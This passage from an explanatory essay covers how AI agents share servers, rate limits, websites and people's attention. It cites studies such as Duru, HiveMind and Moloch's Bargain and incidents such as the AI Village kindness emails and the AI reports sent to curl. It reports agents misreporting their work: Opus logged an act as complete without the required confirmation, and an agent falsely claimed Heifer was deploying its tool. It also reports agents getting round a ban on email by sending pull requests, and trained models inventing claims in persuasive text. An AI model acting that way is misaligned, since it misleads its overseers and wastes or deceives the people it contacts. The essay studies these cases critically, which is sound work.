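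Giving each principal an equal share looks less fair when one is a company whose nine agents serve nine employees and the other is a freelancer. The resource's owner can give the company a larger weight because its extra agents serve extra people, but the agent shouldn't decide this for itself. The unit used to divide shares can also be too broad. Maven Central, for example, counts unrelated organisations behind one internet address as a single consumer.

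### Fairness between agents on model servers

Most agents share at least one resource, the servers that run their language model. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) examines how evenly these servers share resources among agents and introduces Duru, a system designed to make that sharing more even.

One way to measure an agent's share is by its slowdown, which is the time its model calls take on the shared servers, including waiting, divided by the time they would take if the agent had the servers to itself. If ten minutes of work takes thirty, the slowdown is 3. Counting tokens wouldn't work, because the server time needed per token varies with the length of the agent's context (the text the model has to process) and with what else the server is processing. Small delays to single requests can also add up over a long chain of calls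 and make a task very late.

A high slowdown may only mean the servers are busy. Lee and colleagues therefore compare each agent with an ideal system that divides capacity equally among the active jobs. A normalised slowdown of 1 means the agent got its fair share, and anything above 1 means it got less. A main agent and its sub-agents count as one job and divide one share, so starting sub-agents doesn't increase that share. But a principal who starts nine separate main agents still gets nine shares, so Duru solves only part of the unit problem.

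They traced the unfairness to three layers of the system:

- **The hardware.** A server advances many requests in step, so one with a long context slows all the others. When half the agents had prompts of 16,000 tokens and half had 176,000, the first group's normalised slowdown was 19–24% higher.
- **The scheduling software.** A server can keep an agent's processed context in memory while the agent waits for a tool, which saves repeating work but keeps others out. In one test this brought the median normalised slowdown down from 1.4 to 1.0, but the 99th percentile, the level that only the worst-off 1% of agents exceed, went up from 6.6 to 10.7.
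- **The router that assigns requests to servers.** Limiting how many agents it admits protects those already inside and makes the rest wait, and short jobs suffer most.

Duru tracks each agent's normalised slowdown and serves the ones furthest behind first. If memory is full and an agent has fallen behind its fair share, Duru admits it anyway and pauses others. Lee and colleagues tested it in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, using recorded sessions of real coding agents. Compared with a strong existing system, Duru cut the 99th-percentile normalised slowdown by 44.4% on average and by up to 79.5%. Its throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the existing system's. Fairness got worse in one combination, where long prompts were slowing everyone else's output, which a better queue couldn't fix.

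They also replayed 48 hours of real traffic in a simulator that could add and remove servers. With Duru, 97.4% of tasks finished within five times the time they would take running alone, using 76 processors on average. With NVIDIA's Dynamo system, 93.4% did, using 89 processors on average.

A single agent can't do what Duru does, because it doesn't know how long the other agents are waiting. It can compare how long its own calls take now with how long they take at a quiet hour. If they now take three times as long, it can infer that the service is crowded, but not whether any other agent is waiting longer.

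### Reserved compute that stands idle

An agent working out its share should count all the resources it holds, including those it isn't using. It might keep its context in memory while it waits for a tool, or reserve processors and leave them idle. If it reserves eight processors for ten hours and runs them for three, it has used 24 processor-hours but should count all 80, because nobody else could use the other 56.

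Holding on to idle capacity sometimes makes sense. Lee and colleagues assumed in their simulation that a server takes eight minutes to start from cold. An agent that expects a two-minute pause would lose more by releasing the server than anybody else could gain. If it expects to wait an hour for its principal's answer, it should let the server go. Duru removes a server that has been idle for five minutes with nothing waiting. Lending is often better than releasing. In Backpressure, when high-priority customers leave some of their request capacity unused, the next class can borrow it at once.

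Rules against idleness can backfire if they measure only activity. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave users dedicated machines as long as they kept them busy, for instance 80% of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. An agent told to keep utilisation high might do the same, so it should be told to release what it doesn't need.

### When the number of other users is unknown

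Calculating a max-min share requires the number of users and their demands, and an agent on a public service usually knows neither. If the owner publishes a suggested rate or a count of active users, the agent should use that. Otherwise it can start from its own deadline. For example, an agent with 24,000 requests to make in eight hours on the 600-request service needs only 50 a minute. If the service has no more than twelve users, that is within an equal share, and the agent can run at that rate without knowing the exact count.

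When the deadline is tighter, the agent can use refusals to estimate total demand. In the overnight job, the service answers 120 requests a minute, and a third of the agent's requests fail at full speed. If failures fall evenly, 180 requests must be arriving, of which 80 come from other users. The agent's fair share also depends on how many users are sending those 80. If four people want 20 each, the agent's max-min share is 40. If one user wants all 80, that user and the agent should get 60 each. An agent that can't tell should take 40, because that can only slow its own job, and its principal can ask for more speed. If it wrongly takes 60, other people's requests fail and they won't know why.

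The estimate also requires a known capacity. Backpressure depends on fixed, published limits and on having no outside users. Kosorin and colleagues suggest that if the limits change over time, a client could probe for them by raising its request rate gradually and cutting it when requests are refused.

### What if everyone did this?

An agent that knows little about the other users can still ask what would happen if everyone in its position did what it is about to do. Philosophers call this universalization, and the best-known version is Kant's. Anthropic's advice that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending it the same message is similar, and researchers have also prompted language models with the question in experiments.

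Running the overnight job at full speed fails this test, because five agents each sending 100 requests a minute would lose most of their requests. At 24 each, they would lose none. When their users have the same needs, the agents can therefore all use this test to arrive at an equal split without exchanging messages. An agent also can't excuse its extra requests by saying they hardly matter, since every other agent could say the same.

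Asking what would happen if everyone sent at the same rate is misleading when needs differ. Among the users who want 50, 100, 300 and 400, the third might consider sending 225, its max-min share. If all four sent 225, the total would be 900 and a third of the requests would fail, so the user would reject 225 even though sending it harms nobody. The highest rate that all four could send is 150, and limiting everyone to that would again leave 150 requests a minute unused. It works better to ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule that takes needs into account, such as "send what the job needs, up to the max-min share". If all four users follow that rule, they send exactly 600, the service's full capacity. An agent that doesn't know the others' needs can start from the equal split and go above it only when it finds unused capacity.

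The test also fails if an agent describes its position too narrowly. If "everyone in my position" means every agent with 10,000 requests due at 00:30, there may be only one such agent, and running at full speed would pass. The description should cover everyone who uses the resource and wants more of it.

Asking what would happen if every agent did the same sometimes rules out a helpful choice. If every agent moved its bulk work to 3 a.m., the service would be overloaded then, but an agent that moves its work while most others don't reduces the evening load. This is usually a good defense of the choice when people make it, because they won't all move. It is weaker for a thousand copies of the same model with the same instructions, because they may well all pick 3 a.m.

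## Pacing requests to a service that others also use

If a thousand copies of one model all start their bulk work at 3 a.m., each has to detect that the service is full and slow down without communicating with the others. Network engineers worked out most of the rules for this decades ago, for programs much simpler than an agent. Ordinary code can follow these rules, so a developer should build them into the software that sends the agent's requests. The language model then doesn't have to decide what to do each time the service refuses a request.

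### From the first request to giving up

1. Read the limit before starting. Services usually publish it, and many report the remaining quota in the headers, the lines of data that come with each response.
2. Leave headroom. An agent that plans to use every last request will run into refusals whenever its count is slightly off or someone else uses the same account.
3. When the service refuses a request, stop sending, and stop any sub-agents too. Major model providers count refused requests against the limit, as Kosorin and colleagues point out, so pressing on wastes quota. The refusal also doesn't show whether requests or tokens ran out.
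4. If the refusal comes with a waiting time, wait at least that long.
5. If it doesn't, wait for a partly random time, and roughly double the wait after each further refusal.
6. After a set number of tries, or once the deadline is out of reach, give up and tell the principal what is finished, what isn't and why.

Before retrying some requests, an agent needs to check whether the first attempt succeeded. A booking that timed out may have gone through, and repeating it could charge the principal twice.

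Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, give a typical formula for the fifth step. After the *k*-th retry fails (with *k* = 0 for the original request), the wait is

*d*ₖ = min(*d*_max, *d*_base × 2ᵏ + *U*)

where *U* is a random number between 0 and *d*_base. With a base of one second, the waits are 1–2 seconds, then 2–3, 4–5 and 8–9, up to the maximum.

This formula works better in their own system, where all retries pass through one shared queue, than it does for independent agents. The random part never exceeds one second, so a thousand clients that begin the fourth wait together all retry within the same second. Once the wait reaches the maximum, the random part disappears. Independent agents do better if they choose the whole wait at random. If each of the thousand clients picks a random wait between 0 and 8 seconds, about 125 retry each second.

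### How retries keep an overload going

Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. It fails for ten seconds, leaving 800 clients waiting, each of which retries every second. When the service recovers, 880 requests arrive in the first second. If refusing requests used no capacity, the service would answer 100 a second, and the backlog would shrink by 20 a second and clear in 40 seconds.

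But refusing a request also takes work. If it takes a tenth as much work as answering one, refusals use up most of the service's capacity, and it can answer only about 13 of the 880. Another 80 clients arrive every second, so the backlog grows, and the overload continues after the fault that caused it has ended. Engineers call this a metastable failure. Kosorin and colleagues warn that software can trigger one by putting refused work straight back in the queue.

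The same 800 clients would do little harm if each retried once, at a random moment in the next 40 seconds. The service would then receive about 20 retries a second on top of the 80 new requests, and that total is just what it can handle. Doubling the waits lowers the retry rate towards that level without anyone having to know how many clients are waiting, and randomizing them keeps the clients from all returning at once.

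### Additive increase and multiplicative decrease

Backoff determines when an agent retries, but the agent also has to decide how fast to send once its requests succeed again. The usual rule on the internet is to add a fixed amount to the rate while all goes well and cut the rate by a fixed fraction when there is an overload. This is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease, or AIMD. Chiu and Jain published an analysis of such rules in 1989, and the congestion control in TCP, which carries most internet traffic, is based on AIMD.

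AIMD also evens out shares. Suppose two agents send 80 and 10 requests a minute to a service with a limit of 100. Each adds 5 at every step and halves its rate when the total goes over the limit.

| Overload | Rates when it happens | Rates after halving | Gap after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 80 and 10 | 70 |
| First | 90 and 20 | 45 and 10 | 35 |
| Second | 70 and 35 | 35 and 17.5 | 17.5 |
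| Third | 60 and 42.5 | 30 and 21.25 | 8.75 |
| Fourth | 55 and 46.25 | 27.5 and 23.1 | 4.4 |

Adding 5 to both rates doesn't change the gap between them, and halving both rates halves it. Other combinations don't even out the rates. If both agents subtracted 5 on an overload instead of halving, the gap would stay at 70. If both raised their rates by 10% at a time and halved them on an overload, the first would always send eight times as much as the second.

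Neither agent needs to know the limit or how many other agents there are. An agent that wants only 20 requests a minute stops adding when it gets there and the others use the rest, so the result is close to the max-min share. Some capacity goes unused, because once the two agents' rates are equal, their total swings between about 50 and 100 and averages 75. Cutting by 30% instead of half would raise the average to about 85, but each overload would close only 30% of the gap between their rates.

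The rule doesn't protect agents that follow it from one that ignores it. Suppose the two agents have levelled out at 25 each and one stops halving. At the next overload, both are sending 55. The agent that follows the rule drops to 27.5 and the other stays at 55. Four overloads later, the agent that follows the rule is down to about 9 and the other is sending 90.

If neither agent halves its rate after a refusal, both eventually lose, because refusals use some of the service's capacity. Suppose each agent reaches 200 requests a minute. If refusals used no capacity, each would still get 50 answers a minute, more than the 37.5 it averaged under AIMD. If a refusal uses a tenth as much capacity as an answer, each gets 33. When the two together send 1,000 requests a minute, the service does nothing but refuse. AIMD is therefore a form of restraint in a social dilemma, and it has worked on the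 internet because most people use whatever rule their software came with. Developers can do the same for agents by making AIMD the default.

### HiveMind and Backpressure

An operator who runs many agents can coordinate them directly. Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind after an incident on 15 April 2026, when they started 11 coding agents at once on a single account with a model provider. Three stopped running when their connections failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The provider had enough capacity to serve all 11 one after another, and the researchers believe that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

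HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider, so the agents need no changes. It limits how many requests are in progress at once, tracks the provider's limits, gives each agent a token budget and lets urgent tasks go first. It uses AIMD to set the limit on requests in progress, raising it in steps of 0.5 while replies are quick and halving it when they are slow or fail. If at least half of roughly the last 20 requests fail, HiveMind blocks all traffic for ten seconds and then sends one test request. It also retries failed requests, so the agent sees only a slow reply.

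The researchers tested HiveMind against a simulated provider that allowed 50 requests a minute. With 5 agents, none failed with or without HiveMind. With 10, 20 and 50 agents, all of them failed without HiveMind, compared with 10%, 10% and 0% with it. The researchers also replayed the original incident with parts of the system switched off. Seven of the 11 agents failed without retries, but none failed without the cap on simultaneous requests. With the complete system, no agents failed in that replay and 18% failed in another run of the same scenario, so a difference of one or two agents means little.

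The comparison also uses a rather weak baseline. The uncoordinated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the result mostly shows that retrying is better than not retrying. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would all return at once and exceed the limit again, but they didn't test agents that each wait a random time before retrying. Their only tests on real models used local servers, which queue requests anyway, and no agent failed with or without HiveMind.

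Kosorin and colleagues chose harder baselines for Backpressure, their gate for companies that serve many customers through one provider account. The baselines were a client that retries with growing delays, the throttle built into Temporal (a system for running multi-step jobs), and LiteLLM (a gateway that manages calls to model providers). Under all three, a task waiting to retry keeps its worker slot, one of a fixed number of places for running tasks, so one customer's refused requests can hold up everyone else's work. A task that Backpressure turns away gives up its slot and returns at a set time. These times don't need to be randomized, because the gate keeps tasks that return together from all reaching the provider at once.

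The share of requests that the simulated provider refused depended on which limit was tighter:

| | Request limit tighter | Token limit tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Client retries | 23.2% | 41.3% |
| Temporal's throttle | 3.1% | 41.1% |
| LiteLLM | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Backpressure | 4.1% | 6.1% |

LiteLLM's 1.2% came with lower throughput. It completed 35 requests a second, compared with 50 for Backpressure and 56 for plain retries. Temporal's throttle counts only requests, so it did nothing when tokens ran out first. Token use is harder to pace because nobody knows how long a reply will be until it arrives. When reply lengths varied, a gate working from estimates alone had 39% of its requests refused. Correcting the count after each reply cut that to 6%, and a single agent can easily make the same correction.

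HiveMind and Backpressure both work inside one operator's system. HiveMind runs on one machine, and Backpressure assumes that nobody else uses the same limit. They stop a company's own agents from crowding each other, but they leave room for other users only if the company sets its own limits below the provider's.

### Taking turns by chance

Agents that don't know each other can still avoid some collisions by choosing at random when to try. If *N* agents share a resource that can serve *C* of them per round, each can try with probability *C*/*N*, so that on average *C* agents try. With seven agents and two places, each tries with probability 2/7, and more than two try in about 32% of rounds. Halving the probability to 1/7 reduces overloads to about 7% of rounds, but leaves half the capacity unused on average.

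Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared this rule with more elaborate agents. Seven agents competed for between one and six places. An agent scored a point for getting in when there was room or for staying out when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Every agent tries independently with probability *C*/*N*.
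2. Identical agents learn from their results.
3. The agents run different language models but don't learn.
4. The agents run different models and learn.
5. They also sense one another's tendencies and form groups.

In levels 3 to 5, a language model received the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds and predicted how many would try next. Code outside the model turned that forecast into a probability of trying. Learning changed how strongly an agent acted on its model's forecast or against it.

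When there were fewer than four places, the random rule overloaded the resource least and level 2 overloaded it most. With one place, the level 5 agents overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, while the random rule would do so in about 26%. With plenty of places, the order reversed, and levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded the resource. The random rule always aims to fill the resource exactly, so it would still overload five places 36% of the time. Part of the advantage of levels 4 and 5 came from leaving places unused, since at level 5 only three or four agents tended to try even when there was room for more.

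The random rule had an advantage because it uses both *C* and *N*, and Johnson's other agents had access to neither. Its result was also calculated rather than produced by running language models. The models in the other levels were tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They can continue a list of digits, but instructing them to leave room for others would not work. Code outside the models also supplied the learning and the groups. Johnson defends using small models by arguing that devices such as hospital monitors will run models of about this size without a reliable internet connection. That may be right for those devices, but the study is weak evidence about agents built on large models.

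Johnson argues that model size doesn't explain the failures, citing a study of larger models that had appeared a month earlier, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026). In that study, three or four agents played a similar game knowing *N* and *C*, and most had an assigned personality, such as cautious or optimistic. With four agents and two places, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and the random rule would do so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson caution that personalities and other settings also differed between the runs, so size may not explain the gap.

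With three agents and one place, a group with optimistic personalities caused an overload in 89% of rounds and a cautious group in 25%, about the same as the random rule. But caution alone isn't enough for agents to share a resource well. Across the whole study, the longest losing streaks among the most hesitant quarter of agents averaged 74 rounds.

All of these models are now old. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model in single-round games with no communication. In games where two players gain by choosing differently, several small open models did almost as badly as possible because both copies made the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did well, but the researchers left them out of the group games because of the cost. Two copies of a capable model can apparently coordinate without communicating, but it is unknown whether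 a thousand can.

Mori and Johnson sensibly suggest having the language model set the probability of trying and ordinary code make the random draw. Raising the model's temperature, the setting that makes its text more varied, is a poor substitute because it doesn't directly randomise the final decision.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

Web crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, can disrupt a small service when they don't pace their requests. SourceHut, a code-hosting site, had dozens of brief outages a week in early 2025, which its founder, Drew DeVault, blamed on crawlers gathering text for language models. He said they requested the pages that took the most computation to produce and came from tens of thousands of addresses, so limiting requests from each address blocked almost none of them.

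Site owners have long used a file called robots.txt to state which parts of a site each crawler may visit. Nearly four in ten of the world's top sites now use it to tell AI crawlers to stay out, according to *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, so a crawler that obeys the file may get a worse selection of news.

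Nothing in a robots.txt file enforces its rules. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* says ignoring the file is legal but bad etiquette, and cites several investigations suggesting that some AI companies ignore it. DeVault complained that the crawlers at SourceHut ignored it too.

An agent that fetches one page for a waiting person puts much less load on a site than a crawler does. But if its task leads it to download the whole site, it is crawling, and it should follow robots.txt and pace its requests as a crawler should. An agent that is allowed to visit a page still has to decide how fast to send requests. On a small site with no stated limit, it can send one request at a time and slow down when replies take longer than they did at first.

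### Extra accounts and addresses

The SourceHut crawlers got around a per-address limit by using many addresses. An agent that spreads one job over extra accounts gets around a per-customer limit in the same way, and it breaks that limit even if no single account exceeds it. Kosorin and colleagues note that model providers set their caps per organisation, so using a second key or account for the same job doesn't entitle the organisation to a higher cap.

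Pacing each account carefully doesn't help. AIMD equalizes the shares of whatever units follow it, so nine accounts that all halve their request rates as required get nine shares, just as nine agents do when a service is split equally between agents.

An agent may use several accounts if the operator permits it, for instance one for each department with its own allowance. An agent that needs more can ask for a higher limit or have its principal pay for one. It should also go to the operator when refusals seem unfair. If Maven Central refuses a light user because it shares an address with a heavy one, the user should contact the registry. Switching to a new address would only hide the traffic from the people who have to manage it.

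### Sites that shut agents out

In autumn 2026 many large sites began blocking AI agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October report by The Verge on the trend. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, for violating its site policies. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, and the banks JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab cited security as their reason for blocking agents. The Verge also wrote that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, the airline said only that it had no booking integration for outside agents and didn't confirm deliberate blocking.

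None of these companies gave server load as the reason, so good pacing wouldn't have got the agents in. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that checks meant to stop scrapers can block agents by mistake. Muse ran into such checks at Walmart, one of Meta's partners.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would by default block both agents and training bots on new customers' pages that carry ads. Its *Your site, your rules* separates agents, which visit a site to complete a job for someone, from bots that index pages for search and bots that collect training data. Under the new default, even a well-behaved agent would be blocked from those pages unless the site's owner changed the setting.

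An agent can't always tell a deliberate block from a mistaken one, and it should stop in both cases. Retrying from another address or posing as a human visitor would override the site owner's decision and give owners another reason to block agents by default. The agent should tell its principal what happened and look for a permitted way in, such as an official interface or a partner programme. If there isn't one, the principal can visit the site themselves.

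## Asking for people's attention when other agents want it too

When a website turns an agent away, the agent can often still email the people who run it. Doing so uses their attention, and hardly anyone publishes a rate limit for that. An agent that crowds a server has its own requests slowed down, but if it crowds an inbox, someone else loses the time and the agent may never find out.

### A one-cent message and a two-minute reader

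Suppose a message costs an agent one cent to write and send, and takes a person two minutes to read. If the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, each message costs the reader $1, a hundred times what the agent spent. If 500 agents each send one, they spend $5 in total, and the reader needs 1,000 minutes, just over two working days, to read them all.

Suppose a reply is worth $20 to the principal. If the agent counts only the principal's costs and gains, writing to strangers pays when at least one message in 2,000 gets a reply. If it also counts the dollar each message costs its reader, and the reader gains nothing from the exchange, about one in 20 must get a reply. At reply rates between those two, the principal profits, but the messages cost the readers more than the principal gains.

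The reader won't spend two days on this. Suppose they spend an hour, which is enough to read 30 messages, and choose which ones at random. Each agent's message then has a 6% chance of being read. An agent that sends a second message raises its chance to nearly 12% and barely lowers anyone else's. If all 500 agents do the same, 1,000 messages arrive and each agent's chance falls back to 6%.

The reader may be better off ignoring the channel. If each message takes two minutes to read and one in 50 is useful, they have to read for 100 minutes to find a useful one. If that message saves them an hour, they should delete everything unread, and the ten senders with something useful to say lose their reader along with the other 490. At two minutes per message, the channel is worth reading only while at least one message in 30 is useful.

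### The AI Village's acts of kindness

The AI Village is a project of the non-profit Sage in which a group of agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursue goals in public. On 22 December 2025 the operators asked them to do random acts of kindness, and said an act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, Claude Haiku sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day and Claude Opus sent 11. The tally had reached 157 acts by Christmas Day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the day-by-day account, so the counts may be slightly off. The account mentions one warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

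*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs one of these acts from the project's logs. Opus wanted to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. It found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals the author's email. The operators had asked for evidence that the recipient was pleased, but Opus only checked that its Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59 before recording the act as complete. Pike was furious. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received.

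Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, responded that the emails had probably wasted very little time. He is right about the amount of time, since 157 emails at two minutes each come to about five hours, spread over many people. Willison objects that nobody reviewed the emails, and that a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

On 26 December the operators barred emails to anyone who hadn't contacted the agents first. The agents switched to preparing contributions to open-source software, and within the hour the operators had to bar pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments too. The operators have since added an approval step, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. An agent names the recipient and the content, and the operators approve only outreach that offers the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who wrote first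 need no approval. The operators added this step because agents often overestimated how much their messages would help people, or didn't consider it at all. An agent can therefore know that a message will take two minutes of the reader's time and still write too often, because it expects the reader to welcome the message.

### curl's security reports

Thank-you notes are easy to delete, but maintainers of open-source software have a harder problem because many of the AI-written messages they get are correct.

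curl is a free program for transferring data, with many billions of installations. In September 2025 its maintainer, Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, put the load at three or four security reports a week, for a team of seven. Assessing one took anything from hours to days and usually occupied several of them. Some AI-written reports were pure invention, and Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one about a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist.

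The curl project tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software, in its account of a Stenberg talk. The project used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. It banned some reporters, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid cash for reports of security flaws.

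The junk mostly disappeared after that, although better models may have contributed as much as the removal of the reward, but the number of reports did not fall. The 11 April 2026 issue of Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*, put the rate at a little over double that of 2025, and the 24 October 2026 issue put it at about ten reports a day. If each takes four hours, that is 40 hours of work a day, or nearly six for every member of a seven-person team.

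daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, gives the share of confirmed vulnerabilities in the spring as 15–16%. Many of the other reports describe real but ordinary bugs. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the advice to throw AI-written reports away, because they are typically accurate, if too wordy, and ignoring a real flaw would leave curl's users exposed. The better reports also take longer to assess. Raising the quality of each message therefore doesn't rescue a reader who is getting too many.

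People using the same tools also find the same flaws. If fifty agents built on one model each report the same bug, the maintainers have to read fifty reports to learn about one bug. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October reporters should file low- or medium-severity flaws on a public tracker, where outsiders can help assess them. An agent can also search that tracker for duplicates before it reports anything.

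The largest delivery caused less trouble. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for security flaws in open-source projects, sent curl one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) says this was a lot, but that curl had asked for it. The findings came with ways to reproduce them and, in many cases, a suggested fix. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one by one.

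### What winning an audience does to the message

Agents that compete for readers can also change the content of their messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each time, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the simulated people preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave.

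The gains were modest. Trained models won between 50% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

GPT-4o was then used to check each message against its source for false or misleading claims. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with the second variant.

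| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't catch an invented detail. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers might punish inventions they can check.

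The effect was also uneven. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches still became more common, but false claims in campaign statements didn't increase on average. Both models are small by today's standards, but the experiment still gives developers good reason not to tune an agent's outreach on reply rates alone. A false claim that gets replies counts as a success unless somebody checks messages against the facts.

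### Buying agents that take the first offer

When the reader is an agent, speed can matter more than wording. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor and businesses' agents send them offers. A customer's agent has to get everything the customer wants at the lowest price. If the customer wants flautas and live music, for example, an order that lacks either is worth nothing to them.

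Every model tested favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60–100% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when it hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some settings.

Taking the first offer does a customer no harm when the offers are equally good, but another result suggests that the agents also chose badly when offers differed. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents wrote to unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them.

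With buyers like these, a seller gains more by answering sooner than by offering something better or cheaper. It also has a reason to send offers before working out what the customer wants, which gives the buyer more poor offers to read. Developers of buying agents can remove most of the advantage of answering early by having the agent collect offers until a set time and compare them in random order. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully without this help.

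### Before the agent sends anything

Before sending a message, an agent should have some evidence that the person wants that kind of message. An invitation is best, as when curl enrolled with the scanner, but a published page that asks for such messages is enough. If the agent had to dig the address out of a code change, that suggests the person doesn't want the message. For cases in between, DB Pro, a software company that has proposed rules for email from agents, suggests contacting only people the agent's owner would have contacted personally. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own opinion of how welcome it will be.

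The agent should then put its effort into one good message. In its disclosure policy, curl asks senders to spend a few extra minutes making a message digestible. In the earlier example, if ten cents of extra checking and cutting reduces the reading time from two minutes to 30 seconds, it saves the reader 75 cents. The agent can also put its questions for the same person in one email. The developer should set a hard limit in code, such as one message per person until they reply, because an agent in a loop won't notice it is being a nuisance. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes getting six emails from an agent within a minute.

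False urgency pushes a message ahead of other people's. Stenberg has complained that every report to curl comes labelled critical, yet the team rates over 90% of submissions below high severity, so it can no longer use the label to spot a real emergency. Willison (2026) discusses an agent that ran a business and often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own ordering mistakes. If a message has a real deadline, the agent can state the deadline and the reason for it, such as an order shipping at four o'clock, and let the reader decide how urgent it is.

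A refusal should end the matter for the agent, its sub-agents and any other agents working on the same job. In an earlier AI Village project, two agents separately asked the charity Heifer International to take up a tool they had built, and two of its staff had to write back to decline. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that one agent decided a polite refusal was "social proof", and that later emails to other organisations claimed Heifer was deploying the tool. A shared record of who has said no would prevent repeat requests. The principal can't override a refusal either. People own their attention, so their "no" has the same standing as the cap an operator sets on a service.

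### Noisy rivals and what readers can do about them

This restraint can put the principal at a disadvantage when readers choose blindly among senders they don't know. If an agent sends the overloaded reader one message while its 499 rivals send two each, the agent has a 3% chance of being read and each rival has a 6% chance. Likewise, a seller that studies a request before answering loses to one that replies at once.

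Most readers choose what to answer by recognising senders, skimming subject lines and remembering who wasted their time. Suppose one agent writes to 2,000 people and 0.1% reply, while another picks 20 likely people and 10% reply. Each gets two replies, but at two minutes a message, the first agent uses up 67 hours of other people's time and the second 40 minutes. These reply rates are invented, and careful selection won't help if nobody wants the product. An agent can answer as fast as it likes when someone has asked it something. If it still can't get through to people, it should tell its principal, who can decide whether to contact them in person.

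Readers can also make noise less profitable. Suppose the reader in the example charged $1 a message and refunded it when the message proved useful. A sender with nothing useful to offer would need a reply to about one message in 20 to break even, so mass mailing would stop paying. Without the refund, the fee might keep out a student who has found a real security flaw but can't afford to report it.

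A reader can have their own agent filter the mail, which costs the sender nothing. That would deal with thank-you notes, but curl's maintainers would still have to assess every plausible report. Filtering agents can also be fooled. In Bansal and colleagues' market, GPT-4o and some small open models made extra payments to sellers that invented awards and reviews, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected.

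Some projects ban agents. Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects, offers a model policy for teams with little time for reviews. Projects that adopt it reject unsolicited AI-generated pull requests, tell people to open a discussion first and bar autonomous agents completely. This protects the maintainers but also excludes useful contributions.

A cap on submissions is less drastic. After a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, many with long generated explanations, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. The limit also applies to people who don't use AI. Contributors can no longer get more of the maintainers' time by sending more, and they have to choose what matters most themselves. An agent with eight fixes has to submit the best two and hold the other six until the maintainers have dealt with those two. It shouldn't open three more accounts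 to get around the limit, even though that would take only a few minutes.

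## Honesty about need, priority and identity

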